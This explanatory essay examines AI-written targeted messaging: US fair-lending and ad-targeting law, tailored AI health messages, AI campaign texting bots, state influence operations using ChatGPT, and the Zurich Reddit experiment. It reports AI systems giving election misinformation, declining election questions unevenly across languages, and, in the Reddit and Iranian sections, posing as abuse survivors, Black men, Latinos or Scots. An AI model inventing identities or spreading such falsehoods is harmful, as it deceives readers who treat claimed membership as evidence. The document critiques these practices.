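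In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. Unlike the housing case, the suit relies on the city's own human rights and consumer protection laws. Relying on local law matters more now than in 2022, because the federal government has turned against the legal theory most useful for challenging a biased algorithm.

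### What American law forbids in December 2026

An algorithm that shows a job ad mostly to men probably has no intent to discriminate, and the advertiser may not either. The natural way to challenge the result is therefore a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent. Whether a plaintiff can bring one depends on what the ad is for.

| | Housing | Credit | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
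| Main federal laws | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; Age Discrimination in Employment Act |
| Covers sex? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers age? | No | Yes, for anyone old enough to sign a contract | Yes, from 40 |
| Allows disparate-impact claims? | Yes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 | No, according to the regulator; the Supreme Court has not ruled | Yes, under Supreme Court rulings |

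An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, but agencies can rewrite their own regulations and decide which cases to pursue. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department made a similar change in July 2026. The department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

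The change has gone less far in housing. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin, according to the housing department (HUD) in the Federal Register (2026). HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. But HUD also plans to prioritise cases of intentional discrimination, so private plaintiffs would have to bring most disparate-impact cases.

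Credit rules have changed the most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed a major revision in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments and adopted the revision unchanged in April 2026. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July and affects advertising in three main ways.

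It states that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act's text contains no language about effects, and that earlier regulators relied entirely on congressional reports from the 1970s. A lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral-looking feature as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

The rule also narrows the ban on *discouragement*, which stops lenders from deterring people before they apply. Without such a ban, a lender could put up a sign offering credit only to people under 65 without ever rejecting an older applicant. Previously, a lender could not make a statement that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. Now a statement breaks the rule only if the lender knows or should know that it would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of that trait. The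 CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes this as a focus on "statements of intent to discriminate", but the rule is somewhat broader, since "should know" also covers a careless lender.

Finally, under the rule, encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging people who were not "intended recipients" of the message. The CFPB defines intended recipients as anyone the lender could reasonably expect to receive the message. Decisions about where to advertise no longer count as statements.

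Critics told the CFPB that targeted advertising excludes people by not reaching them, and that lenders could escape liability by defining their audience narrowly. The CFPB replied that a message is unlikely to discourage people who never receive it, and that outreach to underserved groups can widen access to credit. Both points are reasonable, but they don't really answer the objection about people who never hear of an offer. The CFPB concedes that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns, and that some consumers may not learn about all the credit available to them.

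Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' view that the old rule had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities.

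State law still applies too. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment and other areas, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. A national advertiser therefore can't assume that a campaign is lawful because the CFPB would allow it. (European advertising rules take a different approach.)

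### One mortgage ad, two audience plans

Suppose an American mortgage lender asks a language model for an ad aimed at men, and the model writes, "Guys, stop paying your landlord's mortgage. Apply for a home loan this month and get $1,000 off your closing costs." The wording is a little crass, but the offer is true.

Under the first plan, the lender also runs a version for women and a general version, with the same discount and the same budget. It makes all three available to every adult in its lending area. It checks who is seeing them, as far as Meta's reports allow, and moves money between versions if women are seeing too few. Everyone who applies that month gets the discount, whether or not they saw an ad. This plan is very probably lawful, because the lender offers men and women the same loan on the same terms even though the ads differ, and the CFPB's rule expressly permits statements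 that encourage one group to apply.

Under the second plan, the lender runs only the version for men. The ad's settings still include all adults, but the lender knows from earlier campaigns that this kind of wording reaches far more men than women. Only people who apply through the ad get the discount, so a woman who finds the lender's website on her own pays $1,000 more than a man who applied through the "Guys" ad.

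The discouragement rule may not help her much. The lender could expect some women to see the ad, so women count as intended recipients, but a court might well decide that "Guys" alone would not make a reasonable woman expect a refusal. The lender would have been safer under this rule if it had shown the ad only to men, because women would not have been intended recipients and the rule would not have treated the ad as discouraging them.

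The discount is a more serious problem. If the lender chose the wording to give men better terms, it used the text as a proxy for sex, which the CFPB's rule still forbids. Internal messages or test results might prove that intent. Intent would be much harder to prove if the lender merely picked the cheapest ad and ignored who was seeing it.

The woman could then turn to the Fair Housing Act, because the loan is for a home and the Act bans sex discrimination. Under the 2015 ruling, she could challenge the effect of the campaign without proving that anyone meant to exclude her. She would still have to show that the lender's practice caused the disparity, and the lender could try to justify the practice. If the ad had been for a car loan, she could not have used the Act and would have needed evidence of the lender's intentions, a helpful state law, or a court willing to reject the CFPB's reading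 of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

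## Honest outreach: health messages and campaign texts for particular communities

Health agencies usually tailor messages to reach people their standard material has missed. Few people object, even though the technique is much the same as the mortgage lender's. It is less clear how much good tailoring does, because most studies compare the tailored message with a rather weak alternative.

### Ads for Somali American teenagers

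The closest thing to a controlled test of AI-written health messages for an ethnic community comes from Minnesota. Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026), in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, made four one-minute video ads for an online programme that teaches Somali American teenagers to think critically about ads for unhealthy food. ChatGPT drafted the scripts, and the team made the videos with CapCut, a video editor with AI tools. A Somali American reviewer commented on the scripts, and two teenage advisers helped choose the characters' skin tone, voice and clothing. Somali Americans then did three more reviews before the ads were final. The work took two months, and each teenage adviser was paid $50 for about two hours of work.

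Two of the ads were culturally tailored, drawing on focus groups with Somali American teenagers. The other two imitated the health ads those teenagers said they usually saw. Each kind had one version for ages 11 to 14 and another for ages 15 to 19. The team then randomly assigned 230 Somali American teenagers to watch one ad each.

The tailored ads scored 0.69 points higher for liking on a nine-point scale and 0.23 points higher for personal relevance on a five-point scale. Teenagers who saw them also scored 0.38 points higher on a seven-point scale for intention to use the programme, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Cultural tailoring had a larger effect on teenagers who identified strongly as Somali, but it did not lead them to write down more thoughts about the ad. Tailoring by age had no effect on any measure. Simenec and colleagues did not track whether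 anyone signed up.

The comparison is biased towards the tailored ads. To imitate typical ads, the team had ChatGPT include features such as exaggerated or unrealistic language, while the tailored scripts had features such as evidence for their claims. Teenagers of any background might prefer an ad with evidence to one with exaggeration, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with Somali culture. The study needed a third ad, as well made as the tailored ones but meant for teenagers in general.

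### One script, two presenters

An experiment in Delhi avoided that problem by keeping the words identical. For *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve doctors, pharmacists and community health workers about false beliefs among local women. They picked ten to correct, including the beliefs that vaccines cause infertility and that infertility is always the woman's fault. A language model drafted a Hindi script on each, and two health workers checked that every script used words local women would understand.

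Google's video generator, Veo, then produced two twelve-minute videos from the same script. One presenter looked like a local health worker and introduced herself as Ganga Devi, while the other looked like a Western woman and called herself Amy. Both said at the start that they were artificial health assistants.

The participants were 434 women with little schooling. Their answers to five questions produced a score from −1 (full belief in the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection).

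| Group | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Ganga Devi | 0.203 | 0.324 |
| Amy | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| No video | 0.039 | – |

According to the paper's abstract, the Ganga Devi video reduced belief in misinformation by 30 per cent. That figure compares her viewers' final score with the score of women who saw no video, but more than half of the difference existed before anyone watched a video. Her video moved viewers about 15 per cent of the way from their starting score to full rejection of the misinformation, and Amy's moved viewers about 7 per cent. After adjusting for starting scores, Ganga Devi's viewers finished 0.099 points ahead of Amy's, which is about one step on the five-point answer scale for one of the five questions.

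Three weeks later, the advantage was concentrated in beliefs that family and neighbours enforce, such as blaming the woman for infertility (0.192 points). For gaps in medical knowledge, such as what a vaccine does, it was 0.041 points and could have been due to chance. Rani and colleagues argue that any credible source can fill a gap in knowledge, but that a woman who gives up a belief her mother-in-law insists on needs the backing of someone with standing in her own community. This is plausible and would explain a good deal about when adaptation is worthwhile. But the advantage disappeared at two weeks and returned at three, which the theory doesn't predict. The women also watched in groups, so they may have influenced one another.

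Amy isn't really a neutral presenter either, because a Western woman explaining menstruation in Hindi to women in a Delhi slum is closer to a false profile than to a general message. The experiment may mainly show that a badly matched messenger does worse.

When interviewers asked whether the presenter was a real person or computer-generated, about half of the women who had watched a video thought she was real, even though both videos included a statement that she was not.

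### Relevance ratings and clichés

A health service might ask whether it still needs a specialist to adapt its material. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, had AI and a Syrian-born psychologist each translate two Swedish therapy exercises into Arabic and adapt them for Arabic-speaking migrants. The psychologist took four and a half hours. 128 Arabic-speaking migrants and refugees, mostly in Sweden and Denmark, then rated two texts each without knowing who had written them.

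On the first text they read, readers gave the AI versions an average of about 18.5 out of 25 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's about 16.4, a significant difference. On the second text there was practically no difference, and the two did equally well on acceptability throughout. The experiment included only one psychologist and no patients. It also had no plain translation for comparison, so it can't show whether cultural adaptation was worth doing.

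AI-written messages can rate well on average and still include bad mistakes. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's experiences with AI, a woman asked ChatGPT for captions for a youth conference and got slang that she thought would offend Black teenagers. *OpenBloom* (2026) describes a reproductive-health chatbot in urban India whose developers had put a lot of work into the prompt. The chatbot still kept treating contraception as an individual's decision, when for many of its users it was a family's. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of whether models' health advice takes account of a person's cultural norms, reports that GPT-5.2 averaged at most 36.1 per cent even when the prompt described the culture explicitly. Models adapted least to the people who followed their culture's norms most closely, who are presumably the people adapted messages are meant for.

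Starting from messages that the group already likes seems to work better than naming the group. In *HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, researchers gave Microsoft's Copilot the messages that a youth panel had rated highest, including "No glove, no love", and asked for more like them. Copilot wrote 146. The researchers kept 70 after removing repetitive ones, and the panel liked nearly all of those. The study had no control group, and liking a text about condoms doesn't mean that someone will use them.

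### Texting with a candidate's bot

Political campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI more to reply to voters than to write the first message. A person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, according to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, and the AI takes over when the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, NPR). Convos, one company selling this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026.

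The bots draw mainly on information about the candidate. Convos uses the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). UC Merced's *Receive a lot of campaign texts?* explains that campaigns in general can choose whom to text by combining public voter records with phone numbers they buy, and that they can often see whether someone voted in past elections but not for whom. Javaid's report doesn't name any voter file that the AI companies used, but it describes the bots learning what each voter wants and passing it on to shape later messages. A voter who tells a friendly bot that she is worried about her husband's immigration papers may not realise that her answer could be used this way.

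Javaid reports that about 5 to 10 per cent of recipients reply to the texts, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more messages, so between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients has a long conversation. Even if these conversations persuade people as well as the ones in paid experiments, they reach very few voters. The companies' figures count replies and conversations but don't measure any effect on votes.

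North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that voters are texting with an AI, and New Jersey was considering its own rule. Convos encourages its clients to do the same, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Campaigns were less open about the practice in public. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another of the companies, told Javaid that clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public will react.

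Javaid doesn't mention any human review of the replies. Convos promises an answer within 30 seconds, and a bot may be talking to thousands of people at once, so a person could hardly approve each message. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells texting tools to progressive campaigns, warned that a bot might give false information, or that someone might coax it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all, though he concedes that a disclaimer makes it a lot better. Both men sell competing services, though their objections may still be right. A voter in Cleveland complained that she had no idea who was on the other side of the conversation.

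Campaigns argue that the bots let them listen to far more people than volunteers could. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used the bots anyway to make people feel heard. This is a reasonable defence if somebody in the campaign reads what voters write, but otherwise their replies reach only software.

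### The same question in Spanish

Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Javaid that his bots reply "in any language". This could be their most valuable feature for a voter who speaks little English, since few campaigns have volunteers who can answer questions in Somali or Tagalog. But a wrong answer can be harder to notice when the Spanish is fluent, and a campaign manager who doesn't read Spanish won't catch it.

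The best-known evidence comes from *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* (Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría, 2024), which reported on a test of five leading models with questions about the coming American election. According to the AI Incident Database, 52 per cent of the Spanish answers and 43 per cent of the English ones contained misinformation or left out something important. The nine-point gap drew the headlines, but the English rate was also high. Some models wrongly inferred the country from the language and answered Spanish questions with information about elections in Latin America or Spain. Proof News reported that Google's Gemini began its English answer about voter fraud by calling it "incredibly rare", but began its Spanish answer with a list of ways to root it out.

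Safeguards varied between languages as well. Microsoft had set Copilot to decline many election questions, and *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often it did so. On average, Copilot declined 93 per cent of prompts about the European Union's elections in English and 23 per cent in Greek. The number of people who speak each language doesn't explain the pattern, because Copilot declined prompts about the American election least often in German, at 20 per cent.

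All of those models are now obsolete, and newer ones do better in at least some respects. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026. It found improvements, but the chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, assesses six leading models on accuracy, their handling of false claims, the sources they cite, and whether their answers get worse in Spanish. One interviewee in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) found that translating a question still changed both the answer and its sources.

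Even when a clinic or campaign has checked the English version of a message, someone who reads the other language has to check the dates, places and eligibility rules again. A live bot needs to be tested with questions in every language it offers. Otherwise Spanish speakers may get worse service from a message meant to include them.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

*Checking the facts* has the clearest justification, because the error rates show how many mistakes there are to catch, and a mistake such as a wrong polling date harms the person who relies on it. However, none of these studies compared checked messages with unchecked ones, and accuracy may not make a message more persuasive. In the large British experiments, telling GPT-4o to use facts made it more convincing but less accurate.

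*Community review* has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Simenec and colleagues call it unethical to adapt health material with AI alone, but reviewers worked on all four of their ads, so the experiment can't show what review added. Demetry and colleagues' results suggest that an AI adaptation can get good ratings on its own. Review is probably most useful for catching the occasional awful line, like the conference slang, that an average rating hides. It is also cheap, at $50 for two hours.

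*Naming the sender* has some support. Rani and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which corrections sent over WhatsApp by a trusted civil-society organisation improved people's knowledge and changed their behaviour. Disclosing the use of AI doesn't seem to make messages much less persuasive, since a label made no significant difference in the personality experiment and the Delhi videos worked despite having one. But half of the women who watched those videos still thought the presenter was a real person, so a single announcement at the start may not be enough. A texting bot could repeat it during long conversations.

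*An easy way to opt out* isn't supported by an experiment here and doesn't need to be, because people are entitled to be left alone whether or not that improves the results. US law gives voters limited help. The national Do Not Call Registry doesn't cover political calls and texts, as Axios' *Illinois midterm robotexts and calls could help voter turnout* (2026) points out, although some of them require the recipient's prior permission. Voters who want the messages to stop therefore depend largely on campaigns to honor their requests.

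## Posing as a member of the community: Storm-2035 and the Reddit experiment

A campaign bot texts in its candidate's name, though it may hide that it is a bot. Other people have used language models to write as members of communities they don't belong to. Iranian propagandists posed as Latinos, Scots and Irish people on social media. At about the same time, University of Zurich researchers posed as an abuse survivor, a Black man and many others on Reddit, a discussion site.

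### From Persian instructions to Latino and Scottish posts

Microsoft named the Iranian operation Storm-2035 in August 2024. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) describes four websites that posed as news outlets for opposite ends of American politics. Nio Thinker was for liberals and called Donald Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur" in one article. Savannah Time claimed to be a "trusted source for conservative news" in Savannah. The operators seem to have used AI tools to rephrase articles stolen from American publications.

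A week later OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote for the operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites and short comments for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. One used the hashtag #DumpTrump and another used #DumpKamala. The operators produced some of the comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other users' posts. This is an easy way to sound like a member of a group, because a real member probably wrote the original.

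OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), a longer account from October, adds that the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. Meta linked the account to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. The accounts also posted about beauty and fashion, possibly to build a following, much as the Russian trolls of 2016 had done with innocuous posts.

The operators came back. In *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), published in February, OpenAI reported banning five more accounts. One of them had written both for a Storm-2035 website and for the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that Reuters had exposed in 2018. Some of the five used ChatGPT for propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish as foreign languages. OpenAI notes that analysts had linked earlier Iranian activity to people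 who had taught English. If these operators were language teachers, ChatGPT may have helped them more by saving time than by giving them a skill they lacked.

OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (June 2025) gives the clearest account of how the false identities worked. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and asked for posts in Spanish or English, usually a dozen at a time. X accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then published the posts. Many of the accounts had profile pictures of young women whose phones hid their faces, and some of those pictures were apparently copied from Pinterest.

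One Spanish post accused Trump of building hatred instead of a wall and continued, in OpenAI's translation, "we Latinos raise our voices, histories and collective strength". The English posts supported Scottish independence and Irish reunification. These posts had little to do with Iran, but the accounts posing as Latinos also claimed that Iran's military power had forced Washington to negotiate on Iranian terms. A Latino reader might have trusted this claim more from someone who seemed to be a fellow Latino than from the Iranian government.

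The imitation wasn't especially good. The Latino posts that OpenAI reproduces are slogans about diversity and inclusion, with no detail that only a Latino would know. One account that normally wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about air strikes on tents in Gaza. OpenAI suspects this was an operator's mistake.

### How many people saw the posts

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and hardly any genuine users seem to share its posts. A Category 2 operation uses several platforms, but hardly any genuine users seem to share its posts either.

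The August 2024 operation was at the low end of Category 2, and most of its posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. The February 2025 activity got the same rating. One of its X accounts followed 895 others and had 157 followers. By June 2025 the operation had dropped to Category 1. A typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, so a batch of a dozen would have collected roughly 2,000 to 4,000 views.

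Later evidence is less reassuring. In March 2026 the Clemson University Media Forensics Hub (2026) described at least 62 accounts that it attributes to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Spanish-language accounts claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, and the English-language ones in Scotland, England and Ireland. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that some of the network's posts went viral and its accounts collected millions of likes and reposts in total. In a separate report, Clemson estimates that, by one measure, an Iran-linked network produced at least 4 per cent of the discussion of Scottish independence on X in early 2024, and it considers the true share likely to be higher.

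These findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI judged the posts it could match to ChatGPT, on one platform, while Clemson looked at whole accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky. The 62 accounts also may not all belong to the same operation. But at least some of the activity overlaps. O'Connor (2026), in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, studied four X accounts that posed as young people from Northern Ireland and used ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Clemson both place those four in Storm-2035.

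The 2026 accounts also show why a low number of likes can reveal little about a fake member's purpose. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report that accounts posing as Scottish attracted followers with pictures of the Scottish landscape and posts about independence. According to The Jerusalem Post, the accounts began posting Iranian propaganda about the war within 24 hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February, and some later praised Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as a martyr. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson hub, told PolitiFact that the operators create such accounts by hand and work them into particular online communities before using the influence they gain. Most of the effort goes into the account, and a language model only helps with the text. Because few Scottish nationalists mourn Khamenei, the sudden change of subject must also have made the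 accounts less credible.

Nobody has shown, though, that any of these accounts changed what Latinos, Scots or Irish people think.

### Chinese immigrants, students and mothers

A Chinese operation posed as community members to influence one or two people instead of a crowd. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial government clients. The team prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly to write English posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, but it also had a plan involving a former Chinese police officer who lived in the United States.

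The team wanted the officer to expose America's "dark side", so it posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors, and asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber encouraging the officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI says this seemed to be a new tactic. If a fake audience that includes a student, a clerk and a mother all asks for the same thing, the community seems to want to hear it, and a real member might then say it sincerely.

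OpenAI found no sign that the campaign about electricity bills had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. This is weak evidence about whether the messages worked, because an appeal to one YouTuber can succeed without getting any likes. OpenAI doesn't report whether the YouTuber or the officer responded.

The most successful operation in OpenAI's later reports depended much less on AI text. In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Some of the think tank's supposed researchers complained that they had no connection with it. In October OpenAI reported on a second Russian front, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators recruited people in the region to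 do the research, apparently without telling them who they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. These recruits seem to have written much of what the centre published.

OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used real local people, whom they had also deceived, instead of invented ones. (The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.) The Category 5 operation is only one case, but it suggests that a propagandist gains more from real people with local knowledge than from generated slogans.

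### What an AI company can't see

Nearly all the details about prompts come from OpenAI, because only the company that runs a model can see what people ask it to write. But OpenAI can't see prompts given to other companies' models or to models that operators run on their own computers. It reports that China's guidance for such operations emphasises open-weight Chinese models, which can be run this way.

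OpenAI can also lose track of text that did come from ChatGPT. In the activity it reported in February 2025, one operator generated articles and apparently rephrased them before publication, possibly to avoid detection. The Russians behind the Social Research Center mainly used ChatGPT for reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material at all. Such reports reveal a lot about an operation's aims, but operators have reason to exaggerate their success to a boss.

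OpenAI is also reporting on misuse of its own product, so it has an interest in low ratings, which suggest that the misuse did little damage, and in bans, which show it acting responsibly. In the June 2026 report it had a further interest, because the Chinese operators were criticising data centres, which OpenAI needs, and a network linked to a second Chinese operation was falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI says the operators exploited genuine public concerns and didn't appear to shift opinion. Still, a company in that position might give a few ignored posts more attention than they deserve. Outside researchers such as Clemson's provide a useful check, though they see the accounts and not the prompts.

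### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from 34 accounts without telling anyone.

Sources give different counts of the replies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700. The archive that the moderators released contains 1,532, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts.

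The draft explains how the system worked. It randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

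The system generated 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the winner through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before one of the accounts published it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

In many of the replies, the accounts claimed an identity. One wrote "as a Black man" and said the Black Lives Matter movement owed its prominence to algorithms and media companies that Black people didn't own. Another described being a male survivor of statutory rape at 15, with details about the woman and her other victims. Others claimed to be a trauma counsellor or to work at a domestic violence shelter. Some lies were more mundane, such as "I work in tech" in a reply to someone who wanted a more intellectual electorate.

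Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label all 1,532 replies. It labelled 42.9 per cent as claiming an identity and 46.1 per cent as referring to the other person's. The second figure is less useful because it seems too high. The published examples include comments that mention a group, such as teenagers or American tourists, without saying anything about the person they were answering. Jaidka and Ahmed checked only 100 of the identity labels by hand, but they found no systematic errors.

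The archive doesn't show which condition produced each reply, so nobody can tell how many of the false identities came from the personalised condition. In principle, a model could pose as a Black man because it had guessed that the poster was Black, or simply because the post was about race.

### Why the persuasion figures are weak

The draft's main claim is that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as people's. It gives the share of replies that earned a delta.

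| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The comparison with people is much weaker than it looks. The human figure is an average over direct replies by anyone, however hasty, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers also restricted the AI to posts that didn't require knowledge of recent events, and they don't say in the draft that the human figure has the same restriction. They placed the personalised replies in the 98th percentile even among experienced users, but this still compares replies to different posts.

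The researchers also left out every post that somebody later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. If people who found a reply annoying deleted their posts more often than people who found it convincing, the AI's measured success rate would be too high. Community members asked how the researchers could know the posters were people and not other bots.

The AI's lies may also have earned it some deltas, because posters believed that a survivor or a counsellor was speaking from experience. People on Reddit sometimes lie about themselves too, but presumably less often than the AI, which did so in four comments out of ten. The figures therefore don't show how persuasive an honest AI would have been. The draft nevertheless relates its results to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, even though it has only perhaps 70 deltas to support the comparison.

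The comparison among the three AI conditions is sounder, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. With about 160 posts in each condition, personalised and generic replies differed by roughly two deltas. Guessing someone's age, sex, ethnicity and politics therefore made no detectable difference, as the larger experiments on tailoring would suggest. Fine-tuning on the community's own successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, although the other two conditions also used different models.

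The draft reports that users never raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, and Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

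### The complaint, the defence and the outcome

The researchers wrote to the community's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April and complained to the university. They asked it to stop publication and discipline the researchers, and asked for a public apology, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The replies had broken the community's rule against undisclosed AI and Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the community is happy to help researchers who ask first, but that this team had manipulated its members instead of observing them (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work on persuasion, which had used a downloaded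 copy of the community's discussions and no unwitting participants.

The researchers argued in their defense that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for opposing arguments anyway. They admitted breaking the rules but thought the importance of the subject justified it. They added, in a Reddit comment preserved by the AI Incident Database, that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions".

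The defence is partly reasonable, because experiments on people who know they are in one have real limitations, and propagandists won't ask for consent. But it only addresses whether the study had to hide the AI, not why the AI had to pose as a rape survivor. The team could have told its models to argue without claiming any identity and still tested whether they persuaded people who thought they were talking to a human. That would still have broken the community's rules, but it would have replaced hundreds of lies with one, that the writer was human. Checking each comment for harm doesn't help much either if the checker doesn't count an invented rape as harmful.

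In April 2024, before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team didn't follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to oppose publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using their data. The committee announced a stricter review process, in which it intends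 to consult online communities before any experiment on them.

### Why false membership is wrong even when it fails

The Zurich team had much better motives than the Iranian operators. It wanted to learn something, and it also disclosed what it had done and had a person read every comment before posting. These are good reasons to judge the two groups differently, but they made no difference to readers, who in both cases saw a false claim that the writer was one of them.

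It matters who is speaking because readers often treat membership in a group as evidence. If a man says he was abused at 15 and never felt like a victim, readers learn that at least one survivor feels that way. If a Black man criticises Black Lives Matter, a White reader may feel freer to agree. The women in Delhi seem to have needed a messenger with standing in their own community to give up certain beliefs. When a model invents the survivor or the Black man, readers give weight to an experience that nobody had.

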